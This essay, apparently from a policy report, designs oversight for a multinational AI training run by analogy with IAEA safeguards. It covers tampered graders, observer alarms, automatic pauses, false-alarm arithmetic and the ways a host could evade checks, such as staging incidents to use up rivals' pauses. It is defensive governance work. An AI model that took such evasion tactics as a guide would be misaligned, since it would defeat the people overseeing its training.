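An observer from country B reruns the approved grader on an answer it has already scored. The log shows a score of 6.5, but the grader now gives 6.9, and no log entry explains the difference. An engineer may have repaired a fault and bypassed the approval software to save time, or somebody may have added a bonus that favors the host. The members should agree before the run starts on who will investigate, who will decide what happened and who can stop the training in the meantime.

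### From anomaly to remedy

Under the IAEA's Statute, quoted in the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspectors report a violation to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it tells the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can take binding action if nine members vote in favor and no permanent member vetoes, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026).

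A governing AI project could use the same five steps but give some of them to different people.

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Governing AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Inspectors find a discrepancy | Any observer reports it to all members at once |
| Inquiry | IAEA staff question the state and may request a special inspection | Observers from both main rivals and a third country examine the records and question staff |
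| Finding | The Board of Governors votes | A technical panel, appointed by all members before the run, decides what happened |
| Decision | The Security Council votes | The panel applies remedies fixed in the charter, and the members vote on anything else |
| Remedy | The state complies and inspectors check | Staff retrain from an earlier checkpoint while observers watch |

The main change is that specialists would decide the facts instead of governments. The members would still choose the specialists, who might feel loyal to the countries that nominated them. Each main rival should therefore be able to reject the other's nominees.

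The panel also needs a standard of proof. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the IAEA's Board may act if the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material, and does not have to prove that a state has diverted material to a weapon. The drafters chose this wording because inspectors were unlikely ever to find a finished bomb. Carlson adds that international fact-finders usually decide by what is more likely than not, and that the IAEA must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation from the state.

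Observers of a training run could rarely prove why an engineer changed a grader, so the panel should be able to make either of two findings. If it cannot verify that a stretch of training was clean, staff repeat that stretch. If it concludes that a member probably tampered with the run, staff repeat the stretch and the member is penalized. The panel could make the first finding quickly because it doesn't require accusing anyone.

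### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before 1991, the IAEA checked only the materials and plants that Iraq declared. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) reports that Iraq ran a weapons programme undetected for a decade, much of it in undeclared buildings at its Tuwaitha research centre. After the Gulf War, the ceasefire terms gave inspectors unconditional access, and within months they had uncovered most of the programme. Until then, a good procedure for handling alarms had been no use, because inspectors could not visit the places where they might have found a reason to raise one. An AI project would have the same problem if its observers could not visit a contractor that wrote practice tasks.

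North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990. By July, IAEA inspectors had found that the plutonium and the waste did not match each other or that account. In September, North Korea let IAEA officials see only the visible part of one suspect building, which the agency later learned had an underground level. The IAEA first tried to arrange an informal visit because it had never demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site. It demanded one on 9 February 1993, and North Korea refused. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's Board found it in violation of its safeguards agreement.

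North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June but allowed only limited inspections. In May 1994, it hastily removed a reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from working out the reactor's history, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the following month and reported a nuclear test in October 2006. Members of an AI project should therefore secure the evidence before they ask for an explanation. As soon as an observer raises an alarm, the machines should block deletion of the logs and checkpoints and send each member a copy of the logs.

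On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found against Iran because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, the IAEA (2025) reported, but a year later they still had no access to the bombed sites.

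Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but inspectors have not verified Iran's stock since the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed under the threat of further attacks. At the end of that month, Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

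The Board took another 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council. Under its Statute, the Board "shall" report a violation, but France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said they had waited to give Iran time to change course (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). The vote on 9 September 2026 was 23 to 3 in favour of reporting, with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which can each veto action in the Council, voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore considers action unlikely, although the Council imposed a series of sanctions after the Board reported Iran in 2006. A correct finding may achieve little if the response depends on a vote among governments that disagree about the accused.

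### Months and years

| Country | From suspicion to finding | From finding to response |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | No suspicion for a decade, then a finding in the first year of post-war inspections | Two to three years to dismantle the programme |
| North Korea | Nine months | Six weeks to a Security Council appeal, 13½ years to sanctions, which followed a nuclear test |
| Iran | About seven years | 15 months to a report to the Security Council |

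An inquiry that began on the first day of a six-month training run and took as long as North Korea's would reach a finding three months after the run ended. An inquiry as long as Iran's could take longer than 14 such runs in succession.

Members of an AI project can postpone the handover, but they may have to repeat all the training done since the tampering. The more they have spent on that training, the more tempted they will be to accept a weak explanation for the alarm.

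Slow procedures may also encourage a government to cheat openly. Iraq had a crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The IAEA concluded that the programme would have been a blatant and easily detected violation, and that war damage prevented Iraq from carrying it out. A government might accept detection if it expected to have a bomb before anyone responded. A host could make the same calculation in the last week of a training run if the handover had a fixed date.

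The charter should therefore set deadlines. It might allow a day to secure the records, three weeks for the inquiry and a week for the finding. This is longer than METR and Redwood spent at OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack, but a full investigation could take longer, so the panel would sometimes run out of time. It should then find that it cannot verify the affected training, and staff would have to repeat that training.

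Even the three weeks may be optimistic. The Security Council expected inspectors to remove Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in 45 days, but the work took until early 1994. Iraq secretly destroyed equipment and documents in the summer of 1991, and handed over many of its remaining papers only after the former head of its weapons programmes left the country in August 1995.

### How many observers it takes to stop the run

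Suppose that seven members each have a team of observers, and that each team has a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in any month, independently of the others. If any one team can stop the run, the chance of a false stop in a given month is

1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13 per cent

Over six months, it is 1 − 0.98⁴², or about 57 per cent. If two teams must raise an alarm in the same month, the calculation also has to subtract the chance that exactly one does:

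1 − 0.98⁷ − (7 × 0.02 × 0.98⁶) ≈ 0.8 per cent

That comes to about 5 per cent over six months. The second rule seems much better only while nobody tampers with the run. If somebody does, and each team has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing that month, the results are as follows.

| Event | Any one team can stop the run | Two teams must agree |
|---|---|---|
| False stop within a month | 13% | 0.8% |
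| False stop within six months | 57% | 5% |
| Stop after tampering that each team has a 30% chance of noticing | 92% | 67% |
| Stop after tampering that only one team has noticed | 100% | 11% |

In the last row, the two-team rule stops the run only if one of the other six teams raises a false alarm in the same month. A team that raises an alarm alone will often be right, because the members would divide the work. If only B's historians can recognise a forged memorandum about B's strait, no second team will confirm their finding.

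The low rate of false stops under the two-team rule also depends on the teams making independent mistakes. If they all used the same AI model to read the logs, one error in that model could set off seven alarms at once. If the teams shared every error, they would in effect be one team, and the chance of a false stop over six months would be about 11 per cent under either rule. Alarms from two teams would be stronger evidence of a real problem if the teams used different tools.

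### Automatic pauses with a time limit

The members could combine the two rules by letting any one team pause the run for up to a week and requiring the panel's approval for a longer pause. Seven teams would raise an average of 0.84 false alarms in six months (42 × 0.02), so the project would lose about six days. During a pause, staff could use the chips to repeat the suspect stretch of training.

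The host should not be able to ignore the pause. The machines could require a fresh digital signature from every member each day and stop when one is missing. A manager could then not let the run continue while lawyers argued about the alarm, although the host could still seize the site by force.

If the week ends without a decision, training should resume from the latest checkpoint, and the members should keep the last checkpoint from before the anomaly. The alarm would remain open, and the charter would forbid a handover until the panel resolved it. The members might have to repeat some training later, but no single team could halt the project indefinitely.

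If the alarm concerns theft of the weights, the site's external connections should stay closed until the panel is satisfied, even if training resumes.

### Bad-faith alarms and blocked halts

A member might raise an alarm to delay the joint project while it secretly trained its own AI, or to extract a concession on something unrelated. If members could call unlimited week-long pauses, one of them could stop the run for good by raising an alarm every week.

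The charter could give each member two automatic pauses per run and restore one whenever the panel judged an alarm reasonable, even if it turned out to be wrong. One member acting in bad faith could then delay the run by only two weeks, and a delay of 14 weeks would require all seven members to act in bad faith. Each alarm should identify a log entry, a checkpoint or other evidence that the panel can examine.

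If pauses are limited, the host could stage harmless but suspicious-looking incidents until its rival had used both of its pauses, then tamper with the run. A member with no automatic pauses left should still be able to ask the panel for another, and the panel should answer within hours. The members should not fine observers for honest mistakes, because fines might lead a small country's observers to keep quiet about anything they could not prove.

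Alarms based on secret intelligence are harder to judge. When North Korea objected that the IAEA had used information from a third party, the agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration. It therefore could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. An AI project could let intelligence guide its observers but require evidence from the project's own records before an automatic pause.

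Governments may not wait for that evidence. Inspectors returned to Iraq in the winter of 2002–03 and within three months resolved most of the concerns governments had raised about its nuclear work. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived weapons programme but needed more time. They had to leave that month, ahead of the invasion. Baute, who was defending his own office's record, wrote in 2004 that nothing found since had contradicted its assessment.

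Other members may have reasons to keep training when they should stop. The host may be paying for electricity, a government may want a finished AI before an election, or a member may know that the run has been captured in its favour. If a halt needed a majority, these members could vote it down. With an automatic pause, they would have no vote in the first week and would then have to persuade the panel.

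Excluding the accused member from any vote would not solve the problem, because its main rival might then dominate the remaining members. Fixing the remedies in advance, as Baruch wanted to do for atomic energy, would be safer because it would leave the members little to vote on. A member that still believed the training run was captured could refuse to accept the AI's authority. The others could go ahead without that member, but then not all the rivals would have accepted the AI.

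### When a member leaves

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The state's safeguards agreement stays in force until it leaves. When North Korea left in 2003, neither the treaty's parties nor the Security Council issued an agreed statement on the country's status. An AI charter should name a court or panel that can settle whether a member has left. It should also make the notice period longer than any inquiry, so that a member under suspicion cannot leave before there is a finding.

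A departing member takes with it staff who know how to train the AI, how the other members audit it and what those audits tend to miss. The remaining members should replace their secret test cases and change any audit method that the departing staff have seen. If shared custody has failed, the member may also leave with a checkpoint that it can retrain at home.

The charter can impose several obligations on a member that leaves, but the others could verify only some of them.

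| Obligation | Could the others verify it? |
|---|---|
| Pay a penalty | Yes, easily if a third party already holds the money |
| Return chips and other equipment | Mostly, by checking them against the inventory |
| Wipe the storage devices at the site | Yes, if all members watch and test the devices |
| Delete every copy of a checkpoint | No |
| Stop using the project's methods | No, though former staff might report violations |

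Deletion is the hardest promise to check because members can use a fingerprint to identify a copy but not to rule out others. If a member wiped its own disks in private, the others could not tell what had been on them. Iraq caused a similar problem when it secretly destroyed equipment in 1991, and inspectors later had to dig in the desert to find out what it had hidden there. The members should wipe the disks together and still assume that a copy may exist elsewhere.

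Staff can return a member's money and equipment, but they cannot simply remove its archives from the model. To remove the archives' influence, they would have to retrain the model from a checkpoint saved before it was first trained on them. If the archives were in the pre-training data from the start, staff would have to restart training from scratch. Observers could verify the new training with the same methods they used for the original training.

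A full refund would make it cheaper to leave, but refusing any refund would discourage a member from leaving even when it had a good reason to go. If the panel upheld a member's alarm and the others then refused to carry out the remedy, the charter could entitle that member to leave with its contributions refunded. A member that left while under investigation would get nothing back until the panel had finished.

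A penalty deters a member that cares only about the expected payoff if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

At the 22.2 per cent detection rate for the hardest models in AuditBench, the penalty would have to be more than 4.5 times the gain to deter a breach. No deposit could outweigh lasting influence over world affairs, but one could deter smaller breaches, such as refusing an interview or missing a deadline for handing over records. A weak penalty might also drive a member away. In June 1994, the IAEA's Board suspended most technical assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later.

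If a smaller member leaves, the others could finish the run after changing the digital keys and checking the departing staff's recent work. If one of the main rivals leaves, training should stop, because the AI could no longer settle disputes between them. Neither rival could resume training from the backups without the other's share of the key.
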